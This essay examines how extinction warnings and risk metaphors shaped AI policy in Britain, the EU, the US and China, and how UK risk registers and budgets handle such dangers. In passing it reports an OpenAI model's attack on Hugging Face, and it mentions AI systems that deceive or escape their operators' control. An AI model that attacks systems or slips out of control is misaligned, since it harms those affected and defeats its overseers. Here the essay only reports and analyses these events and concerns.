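Cheung's case is limited to one country in one crisis. The models, the warnings and the perception of crisis arrived almost together, so there is no comparison case in which the models came out and nobody talked about extinction. An analysis of ideas can show that officials used the language of threat and then changed course, but not that they would have kept to their old course if they had heard the danger described differently. The best evidence would be government papers from April to June 2023, including briefings for the meeting on 24 May, but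 Britain normally keeps such papers closed for 20 years.

Cheung's 2024 essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, describes extinction as an attention-grabbing theme, then turns to more ordinary dangers. Cheung writes that generative AI threatens the livelihoods of journalists and scriptwriters and could push people out of the shared online spaces where they meet and learn. Cheung argues that governments should address these concerns when they regulate AI in the public's name.

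### Did the warnings displace action on present harms?

A stronger version of this complaint is that the warnings served the industry. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, argues this most directly in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead advertise enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Elon Musk and others then called for a pause, but none of them observed it.

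Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that the executives planned this together. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. His main evidence is von der Leyen's speech of 13 September 2023. He writes that she quoted the extinction statement, praised American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds later", and pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months afterwards.

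The speech itself gives a different impression. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen spoke roughly 370 words between the quotation and the praise, which would take nearly three minutes. In between, she called for quick adoption of the AI Act and for a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and she presented voluntary commitments as a bridge until the Act came into force. The Commission did propose loosening the Act, but not until November 2025, more than two years later.

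Kayser-Bril also points out that older official documents, such as one from the US government in 2016, did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The vocabulary has changed since then, but officials had already heard of the danger. The White House's 2016 report on the future of AI discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that long-term concerns about them should have little impact on current policy. Britain's 2021 AI strategy ended with a section proposing work on catastrophic risks, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

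Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered the conditions on which the feared future depends, such as chips, investment and geopolitics. They argue that dramatic stories draw government attention and resources away from present problems and already produce political "lock-in". They cite von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to help write the EU's code of practice, and the Californian bill SB 1047.

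The review is good evidence about the papers it covers, but its claims about policy rest on examples in the introduction, some of which fit badly. SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies' opposition to one of the main products of extinction warnings is hard to reconcile with the view that those warnings were an industry strategy. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* shows that Andreessen's 2023 manifesto treats the idea as an enemy of progress.

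Companies and their critics were both divided over the warnings, and not everyone who wanted lighter rules found them useful. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, called the alarm a "tech panic" and urged policymakers to hold off on new AI laws until it passed. They also made the distraction argument, complaining that exaggerated fears had crowded out reasonable discussion.

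People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still accept that the warnings influenced governments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for the danger, cites Sunak's summit and SB 1047 as signs of that argument's growing role in policy. This role makes the argument's quality more important, but it doesn't show whether attention to extinction came at the expense of other issues.

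The warnings displaced action on present harms only if governments did less about those harms than they otherwise would have. The AI Act is the best test because the Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the warnings, and legislators passed it in March 2024, after them. Legislators kept the proposed rules on AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. They also added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that might pose "systemic risk", at first defined as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The final law therefore covered both kinds of danger, which agrees with Goldmann and Plümer's finding that the European Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed.

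The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties deal most directly with present harms, while the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. This difference gives some support to the view that extinction warnings displace attention from present harms. But the Commission justified the delay by the cost to business and the lack of technical standards, and the same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which are a present harm.

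Britain also offers a small test of whether extinction warnings displace concern about everyday harms. Before the 2024 election, the Labour party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the deepfake offence in 2025, but Labour had still not introduced the rules on powerful models when Ritchie and colleagues published their history that July. The ban on an everyday harm became law first, the opposite of what displacement predicts, though a deepfake offence is also much easier to write.

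Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that dominant stories about AI narrow the choices that governments consider. But they say it is unclear whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other way, and they suggest interviews to find out. Their examples are also mixed, since they describe the British institute as covering misuse, bias and the resilience of society alongside deception by AI models and loss of control.

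The claim that extinction warnings displace other AI issues holds up best for summits, which have a fixed number of hours. The EUI's *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* presents an argument that unexpected capabilities and testing took up "much of the oxygen" at Bletchley, leaving little for the question of who owns and controls the technology. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the summit alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports, early initiatives that concentrated on risks and gave the public little say in what AI should be for. That is a real cost, but no government cancelled a summit on bias to make room for Bletchley, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence in their experiments that extinction headlines made individuals care less about present harms.

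### From "safety" to "security"

After 2023, official wording moved away from extinction warnings. The summit at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit. After a summit in Seoul, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

In Paris, Vice President Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He wanted to talk about opportunity. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

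The order of events suggests that the change of government in Washington was the main cause of the new names. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 and took office in January 2025. An official who joined his administration had said that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain may have wanted its language to match that of its allies, since the British government hadn't changed. The change of government in Washington doesn't explain the summits' new names, because France chose "Action" before Trump was elected. Host governments also like a title that advertises something of their own, which is easier to do with investment than with catastrophe.

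Ritchie and colleagues write that the British institute's fundamental objectives "remained unchanged" after it was renamed. It went on studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether developers could lose control of their systems. But when ministers announced the new name, they also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team on criminal misuse. The institute therefore dropped bias, a present harm, when it dropped the word "safety", under pressure from people who disliked extinction talk as much as they disliked talk of bias. Some critics blame the extinction warnings for neglect of discrimination, but this pressure may be another cause.

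In the United States, testing also continued after the safety institute was renamed CAISI. It turned towards national security and foreign models, but Influence's *AI adoption surges into a transparency vacuum* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with leading developers to evaluate models before release. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had urged Congress to keep the institute when its future was in doubt, perhaps because they preferred one federal tester to fifty state ones.

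The British politician Peter Kyle changed how he talked about AI when he moved from opposition into government. As Labour's technology spokesman in 2023, he called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of dangers that could "end our way of life" and then not acting. In office from July 2024, he spoke of approaching the technology companies with "humility" because they were outspending the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing foreign investment may explain why Labour held back its AI bill. Kyle knew at least as much about the risks in office as he had in opposition, and his change in tone fits Chueri and Törnberg's finding that opposition politicians talk more about threats and governing politicians more about opportunity.

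### The warnings of 2026

Extinction warnings returned to prominence in 2026, this time with news of what models could do. On 3 May, The Spectator Australia's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026) centred its warning on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Readers and legislators who became more worried may have been responding to the model's abilities or to the word "extinction".

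Governments responded mostly to the model. In June President Trump signed an order directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) says the scheme is built around cybersecurity and that the order rejected compulsory licences. Trump was also president in 2025, and his dislike of safety language had not changed, so neither a change of government nor a friendlier attitude to extinction warnings can explain the new interest in testing. A gain in AI hacking ability explains both the timing and the contents of the order.

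The GCSP article also identifies four dangers that governments repeatedly raise: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. Loss of control is the closest of these to the extinction warnings, and also the most disputed. State laws have begun to cover it. California's SB 53, passed a year after the veto of SB 1047, requires developers to report critical incidents, including loss of control. It is more modest than SB 1047, whose supporters had made a more alarming case, and has no equivalent of that bill's broad liability for catastrophes.

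Incidents followed, such as the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, and by September both parties in Congress were proposing AI policies. Incidents and framing partly overlap as explanations for these proposals, because someone has to interpret what an incident means. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) advises governments to prepare before a crisis by giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and working out how to describe an AI crisis so that the public understands it and supports a response. A description prepared in advance is useful if it fits the actual crisis but dangerous if it doesn't.

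In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and their listed precursors and pause advanced AI development. This remedy does match the warning, but Sanders had been calling for limits on AI before Coxon resigned. September was also two months before the midterm elections, when members of Congress have an incentive to introduce bills they don't expect to pass.

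Other proposals call for oversight instead of a ban. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff and the drafters of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan had worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a 269-page draft in June, before Coxon's resignation and the September surge in attention. None of the three bills had become law by early December. The warnings may have made them easier to introduce, but the more important test will be whether any gets a vote after news coverage fades.

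Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister in the summer of 2026. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) reports that the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, saw the handover as a chance to reset policy and asked for general AI rules because of AI's use in benefits, policing and borders. If British policy changes in the next year, researchers will have to separate the effect of the extinction warnings from the effects of the new prime minister and of campaigns on present harms.

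### An order that changed only the name

On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The legal definition stayed the same, which makes this an unusually clean case of a change in wording. A program that sorts job applications, for example, is now officially a form of Super Intelligence, but its legal status has not changed.

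People who warn about extinction reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. The order could make their warnings sound more official, since the government now uses nearly the same word. But a committee used to hearing about Super Intelligence in tax processing and weather forecasting may be less alarmed when a witness uses the word in its original sense. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

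The order required federal agencies, but not state agencies, to adopt the term, so researchers can compare the two. However, the president also signed voluntary commitments with AI companies on the same day, and those could be the reason for any change in federal priorities this autumn. A better test would be to give officials the same budget request under the old term and the new one.

The order also makes a simple measure of policymakers' priorities, counting mentions of superintelligence in federal documents, unreliable. The count will rise steeply after September 2026, and most of the added mentions will concern ordinary software.

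## Gray rhinos in Chinese policy

China is the best place to look for the effects of a risk metaphor because its officials have used "black swan" and "gray rhino" since 2017, while the American order on "Super Intelligence" is only two months old. In January 2019 Xi Jinping told provincial and ministerial leaders to be on high alert against black swans and to prevent gray rhinos. Four months later the Party committee of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people southwest of Beijing, repeated the sentence almost word for word in a plan that the Washington think tank CSIS translated in *How the CCP Governs*. The town's tasks included cracking down on illegal fundraising and guarding against "color revolutions", meaning popular uprisings like those in Georgia and Ukraine.

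The town's notice cites Xi's whole speech as its authority, so the committee would probably have had to write a plan whichever metaphors he had used. The metaphor spread far down the hierarchy, but that doesn't show that it changed what anyone did.

### The campaign against financial risk

The terms "black swan" and "gray rhino" entered official language in China through finance. China's leaders ended the National Financial Work Conference, held every five years, on 15 July 2017. Two days later, a front-page editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that the country needed to prevent both, as Leng reported in *Beijing watches out for 'grey rhino' and 'black swan'*. The newspaper also warned readers that a rhino is slow to react but can still catch them off guard when it charges, as translated by Goldkorn (2017) in *China to tame 'gray rhinos'*.

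The Chinese edition of Michele Wucker's book had come out that February, so officials could have read it before the editorial. But the campaign to reduce debt was older than the book. The dates below come mainly from CSIS's *Timeline of China's Deleveraging Campaign*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Leaders first name deleveraging, or reducing debt, as a policy objective |
| May 2016 | An interview in the *People's Daily* launches the campaign |
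| August 2016 | The central bank begins to tighten credit |
| February 2017 | Central bank teams start drafting common rules for investment products |
| March–April 2017 | The banking regulator issues a series of orders against shadow banking, which is lending outside normal regulation |
| 15 July 2017 | The conference ends, having agreed on a new "super-regulator" |
| 17 July 2017 | The editorial warns of black swans and gray rhinos |
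| November 2017 | The super-regulator holds its first meeting |
| April 2018 | The rules for investment products come out in final form |
| August 2020 | "Three red lines" limit property developers' borrowing |

The campaign began with a different metaphor, 14 months before the editorial gave it the gray rhino label. In the May 2016 interview, an unnamed "authoritative person", whom many took to be Xi's economic adviser Liu He, warned that "a tree cannot grow to the sky". The two big measures that followed the editorial were also in progress before it appeared. Leaders had agreed on the regulator at the conference, and officials had been drafting the investment rules since February.

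A label can still help a campaign. CSIS credits the 2016 interview with ending the leadership's internal debate and setting off more coordinated action, so thousands of officials can learn from an article in the *People's Daily* what their superiors now care about. The 2017 editorial may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Wucker argues for a stronger effect in the interview with Goldkorn, where she connects the editorial with a fall of roughly 5% in small-company and technology shares that day, with the property developer Evergrande's renewed promise a few weeks later to borrow less, and with later policies on mortgages and online lending. She has an interest in the claim, and the share prices don't settle the matter, because that Monday was also the first trading day after the conference. Xi had put financial risk ahead of reform there, according to BOFIT's *China's National Financial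 Work Conference raises debt issue to top-priority status* (2017), so investors had other reasons to worry.

The People's Bank of China mentioned black swans and gray rhinos in one sentence of an article later that year, *Hold the Bottom Line of No Systemic Financial Risks*, but none of its recommendations depend on the metaphors. The rest of the article covers an overall leverage ratio of 247%, officials who fell under the influence of the companies they regulated, and fragmented supervision, which the bank compared to railway policemen each guarding one section of track.

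Property is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that the gray rhino label produced action. In the summer of 2017 the Party's top economic policy office named five possible gray rhinos: shadow banking, the real estate bubble, the debts of state-owned firms, local government debt and illegal fundraising (Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk*, 2017). Local governments had been restricting home purchases since 2016, and *China Moves To Tame Its "Gray Rhinos"*, a December 2017 state-media report reposted by the bank ICBC, counted these restrictions among the successes. But developers went on borrowing, and limits on their borrowing came three years after the office had called real estate a gray rhino. According to Wright's *Grasping Shadows*, the campaign against these risks cut China's credit growth in half, but the property bubble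 grew even larger and burst in late 2021.

In defense of the metaphor, leaders may have been deflating the bubble slowly on purpose, as Wucker describes. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Party doesn't publish the minutes of the meetings where its leaders would have discussed it.

### From shadow banks to Taiwan

Chinese officials soon applied the term to more risks. In November 2017 a foreign-exchange official called economic and market volatility the biggest gray rhino (Yicai Global's *Economic, Financial Market Volatility Poses Biggest Gray Rhino Threat to China*). Wucker recalls officials using the term for urban safety after a fire that autumn, and senior officials in Beijing later using it for American tax cuts. The foreign minister Wang Yi used it for Taiwanese independence, according to CSIS's *China's 20th Party Congress Report*.

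Xi's 2019 speech covered politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself, which is nearly everything a government deals with. During the following New Year holidays, people in Beijing's political circles were asking each other what the swans and rhinos were. Willy Lam, who reports this in the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Warns Against the "Black Swans" and "Gray Rhinos"* (2019), thinks Xi mainly meant threats to the Party's rule, though his evidence is circumstantial. Whether or not Lam is right, if senior officials had to guess which danger Xi meant, the metaphor cannot have directed them to one. It was a general call for vigilance, and they may have relied on what they already knew of Xi's priorities to decide which dangers he meant.

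In the same speech, under science and technology, Xi asked for an early-warning system for technological risks and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving cars and other fields, according to Xinhua's official summary, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. The summary doesn't call AI a black swan or a gray rhino. China has since issued several regulations on AI, but in March 2026, seven years after the speech, the national legislature was still promising only to strengthen its research on an AI law.

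Xi also used the phrase in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, warning that black swan and gray rhino events might occur at any time, according to China's State Council. The warning fits gray rhinos poorly, because people are supposed to see them coming. By then the pair seems to have become a set phrase for danger in general.

### Ding's answer at Davos

Ding Xuexiang gave his warnings about AI at Davos on 21 January 2025 while answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, after his prepared address (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). The address itself, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), mentioned neither a gray rhino nor a Pandora's box. It named AI as one of several flourishing technologies and treated the widening gap between rich and poor countries as the problem. Ding wanted more countries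 to "get on board the fast train" of the digital economy.

Ding first described the benefits of scientific cooperation. He said AI could drive development or become a source of risk, and compared China's approach to driving on an expressway, where nobody dares to press the accelerator without trusting the brakes. He said China would not "engage in excessive international competition", and warned that disorderly global competition over AI would become a gray rhino. He said the rules would decide whether AI became a treasure cave or a Pandora's box, and that the UN should play the central role in making them because it had experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

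That account follows the summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, which is not a transcript. In the summary, countries might be "left to descend" into disorderly competition. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a C-SPAN recording and quotes Ding as warning against allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", which implies that the danger is already present. MIRI's version fits Wucker's definition better, since a gray rhino is a threat that people can see. In the summary the competition becomes the rhino, whereas in Cao's version it leads to one. MIRI warns of extinction from AI and compiled its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to prefer the more urgent wording. In all three versions, the trouble starts with rivalry between countries.

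Ding used "gray rhino" for rivalry, which presented the danger as something that governments do to one another and made diplomacy the natural remedy. Other obvious candidates were an AI system that slips out of its operators' control and terrorists using AI to design a weapon. Either would have pointed to the companies that build the models, including Chinese ones, and to tests or licences as the remedy. Because Ding had just said that China would not compete excessively, listeners could work out which country he thought was at fault.

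The Pandora's box in Ding's answer is also milder than the one in the myth. He used it to mean the bad outcome, and did not say that releasing AI would be irreversible. The image of a car with good brakes suggests nearly the opposite, because the driver keeps control while speeding up.

The gray rhino metaphor did not produce China's proposed remedy either. China had already proposed an international institution for governing AI, within the UN framework, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, fifteen months before Davos. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Chinese officials had often worried about other countries shutting them out of AI governance. Making rules at the UN would help with that whether or not officials saw AI as a gray rhino.

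### Emergency plans without animals

A month after Ding's answer, China published a new National Emergency Response Plan that listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The earlier documents make it unlikely that the government was acting on its own warning.

| Date | Text or speech | How officials described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Decision of a Party plenum | AI safety needs oversight; listed near food, drugs and biosecurity |
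| December 2024 | Draft emergency guide for generative AI | Security incidents that call for a planned response |
| January 2025 | Ding's answer at Davos | Gray rhino; Pandora's box |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI incidents listed with natural disasters |
| April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo study session | A need for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Final emergency guide | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity |
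| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 | "Data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches" |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Loss of control |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the 2024 and 2025 texts, and the passages it quotes mention neither black swans nor gray rhinos. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and reports neither metaphor. Ding used the gray rhino metaphor for AI before a foreign audience, while the Party and its ministries wrote to their own officials about AI in plain administrative language. On financial risk, by contrast, the *People's Daily* and the central bank had used these metaphors at home.

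The emergency guide draws more on China's existing system for handling disasters than on any description of AI. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of every disaster into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the cybersecurity committee that wrote the guide applied the same four phases to AI. The committee adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Officials had been handling floods and epidemics this way long before anyone in Beijing quoted Taleb on AI, though the approach is close to what a reader of Taleb would recommend for black swans.

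It is harder to tell which AI emergencies the planners have in mind. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the list that includes earthquakes that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They want China to require catastrophic-risk tests, which gives them a reason to read the list that way, and they concede that current rules mainly cover harmful content and security. The examples in the Five-Year Plan point to smaller harms. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security", so an *anquan* incident could be a model that escapes control, a hacked server or a chatbot that discusses a forbidden political subject.

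None of these texts deals with disorderly competition between countries. The measure that comes closest to addressing the danger Ding named is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body that China proposed in July 2025 and Xi announced as established a year later. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the new organisation as an attempt to compete with the United States over governance. If she is right, China's response to a warning about rivalry was partly an attempt to compete.

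### Xi and the loss of control

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 was his most prominent on the dangers of AI. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He may have raised it before, since outsiders have seen only summaries of his earlier remarks on AI to the Politburo.

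In this speech, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that China's rules would help to gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not use the swan, rhino or box metaphors. China's ambassador to the UN had used a less reassuring horse metaphor in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that regulation should keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

Xi's warning sounds like Western warnings about extinction, but specialists doubt that it means the same thing. Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published a day earlier, that seems to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A science ministry committee had already written in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and in May 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) reported new national AI guidelines that stressed "human leadership" over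 AI systems. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group has the simplest explanation for the change in emphasis, which is that safety seemed a distant concern to China's leaders while Chinese models lagged, and those models are now near the frontier.

Xi also brought rivalry into the speech by objecting to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) included this complaint in its lead. Foreign guests were in the hall, and promising caution also supported China's claim to leadership in global governance, so the speech is weak evidence of Xi's private views.

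Policy measures are better evidence of China's priorities, though the signs that July were ambiguous. On the day of the speech, China released an action plan on AI ethics that asks countries to sort risks into tiers (Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026)). Media reports at the time suggested that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models. Arcesati thought it unclear whether the discussion of export controls came from worry about unsafe models or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

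### Defining the danger as a contest

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in *China Daily* and on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong Ting (2025) asks why scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI threatens humanity and then go back to competing. Dong's answer, which is also a theory of why governments name the dangers they do, is that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition".

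People could measure the blast and fallout of nuclear weapons and design treaties around them. Nobody can yet show by measurement whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so each party can stress the one that suits it. According to Dong, the United States talks about existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies indispensable to controlling it. Europe talks about ethics, where it can build on its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies similarly stress the kind of safety research they are good at.

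Dong doesn't discuss Ding's answer at Davos, but the theory fits it well. If rivalry is the gray rhino, the UN becomes the place to deal with it, and China has more influence there than in Silicon Valley's labs. The article's account of the United States was already out of date when it appeared in September 2025, because Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that February that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The theory also doesn't easily explain why governments name dangers that are inconvenient to them. Chinese companies lead the world in open models, and Xi encouraged open source in his 2026 speech, yet China's AI safety framework acknowledges that people could misuse such models.

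Dong accepts that a danger can be real even if governments describe it to their own advantage, and still wants solid research and contingency plans. Ding asked for one set of rules with the UN at the centre, but Dong considers a unified framework neither achievable nor necessary. Dong would prefer "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try out different rules and learn from each other's results.

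## Risk registers and budgets

Dong treats the definition of AI risk as a contest between governments. Officials within each government also need a definition so they know who is responsible for each danger. Britain settles much of that responsibility through its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the tenth edition since 2008, came out on 14 July.

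### Who has to deal with the danger

Every risk in the register has an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the owner estimates how likely the risk is in the next two to five years and how much harm it would do. The owner must also make sure plans exist for responding and recovering. An entry therefore gives particular officials work, though they still have to find the money in their own budget or ask the Treasury.

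The UK's National Risk Register covers only acute risks, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as time-limited events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials class climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI as chronic.

The UK government scores acute risks and makes emergency plans for them. Since July 2025 it has described chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks. It scores none of them, because officials think probabilities work badly for slow problems that affect one another. It also lists steps that could reduce each risk, but only as examples that "may not represent current government policy".

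AI first appeared in the UK government's *National Risk Register* in August 2023, as Tech Monitor reported, two months after the extinction statement. The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) names AI as a risk with both chronic and acute implications and gives two examples: more harmful misinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if Britain handles AI badly. Researchers who code speeches tend not to count the second, a fear of falling behind, as a danger. The longer AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

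In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that all risks in the register were under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The July edition kept AI among the chronic risks, though owners of acute risks must show how AI could make those risks worse.

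A good argument for this arrangement is that if AI makes attacks on hospitals easier, the health department knows more about hospitals than an AI department would. The argument is weaker for a system that escapes its operators' control, because the government defines an acute risk as a discrete event needing an emergency response, and an escape would be one. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called on ministers to urgently add acute AI risks to the register.

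The category a risk is placed in can have serious consequences. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths, and they listed pandemic influenza separately as a much larger risk. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford later told Parliament that the figure for emerging diseases was a gross underestimate and had tilted pandemic plans too far towards influenza. Officials had expected a pandemic but prepared mainly for influenza, and Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

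### What a grid can hold

The government plots each acute risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance of it happening at least once in five years, or in two years if it is an attack. Impact combines seven dimensions, including deaths, economic cost, environmental damage and disruption of essential services. The table gives some of the scales from the 2025 edition.

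| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two invented dangers with the same expected loss get quite different scores here. Danger A, with a 30% chance each year of a loss of 10 billion dollars, has an 83% chance of happening within five years. It scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for economic cost. Danger B, with a 0.1% chance each year of a loss of 3,000 billion dollars, scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for economic cost. B's loss is 300 times as large as A's, but its economic cost score is only one point higher. An official glancing at the grid would probably worry more about A.

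Gray rhinos therefore fit the grid best, since they are probable and do great harm. But neither axis measures neglect. The government gives a future pandemic the top impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25%, and it also has a pandemic strategy with about £1 billion in funding and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, according to Defence Online (2026). A danger with that much money set aside for it isn't obviously a gray rhino, but an equally likely and severe danger that everybody ignored would occupy the same square.

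Existential risk fits badly because the impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed 1,500 people and the extinction of humanity would both score 5 for deaths. If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI this century were spread evenly over the years, the chance in any five-year period would be about 0.5%, a likelihood score of 2. The impact score would be the same as for a national power outage. Extinction might not be scored at all, because officials could set it aside as a highly unlikely variation. They could reasonably argue that the register exists to help people plan for emergencies and that nobody can plan a recovery from extinction, but someone else would then have to be responsible for prevention.

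Nobody can plot a black swan, since nobody has thought of it. Officials admit that no assessment can identify every risk, so the government also prepares by building general capabilities, such as stockpiles and expert response teams, to deal with consequences that many disasters share. This is close to Taleb's advice, though officials don't use his vocabulary.

The grid doesn't capture the Pandora's box metaphor either. Officials consider how long the damage would last, so permanent harm may raise a score, but they don't record whether anyone could reverse it. The German council that sorted risks by Greek myth made reversibility a separate criterion. A company's decision to publish a model's weights is also not an emergency in itself, so a register of emergencies would include it only after somebody had used the model to do harm.

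### Why budgets move in jumps

Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors found that most changes in American federal spending are tiny and a few are very large. In a 2009 comparison, Jones, Baumgartner and other colleagues found the same pattern in several Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. If governments funded dangers according to their scores, spending would instead change gradually as the estimates changed.

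They argue that officials have too little attention to reconsider every programme every year, so most programmes get last year's sum with a small adjustment. A bigger change needs the agreement of many people, some of whom would lose money by it. This resistance keeps spending nearly constant while pressure for change builds, and once the pressure is strong enough, spending catches up all at once.

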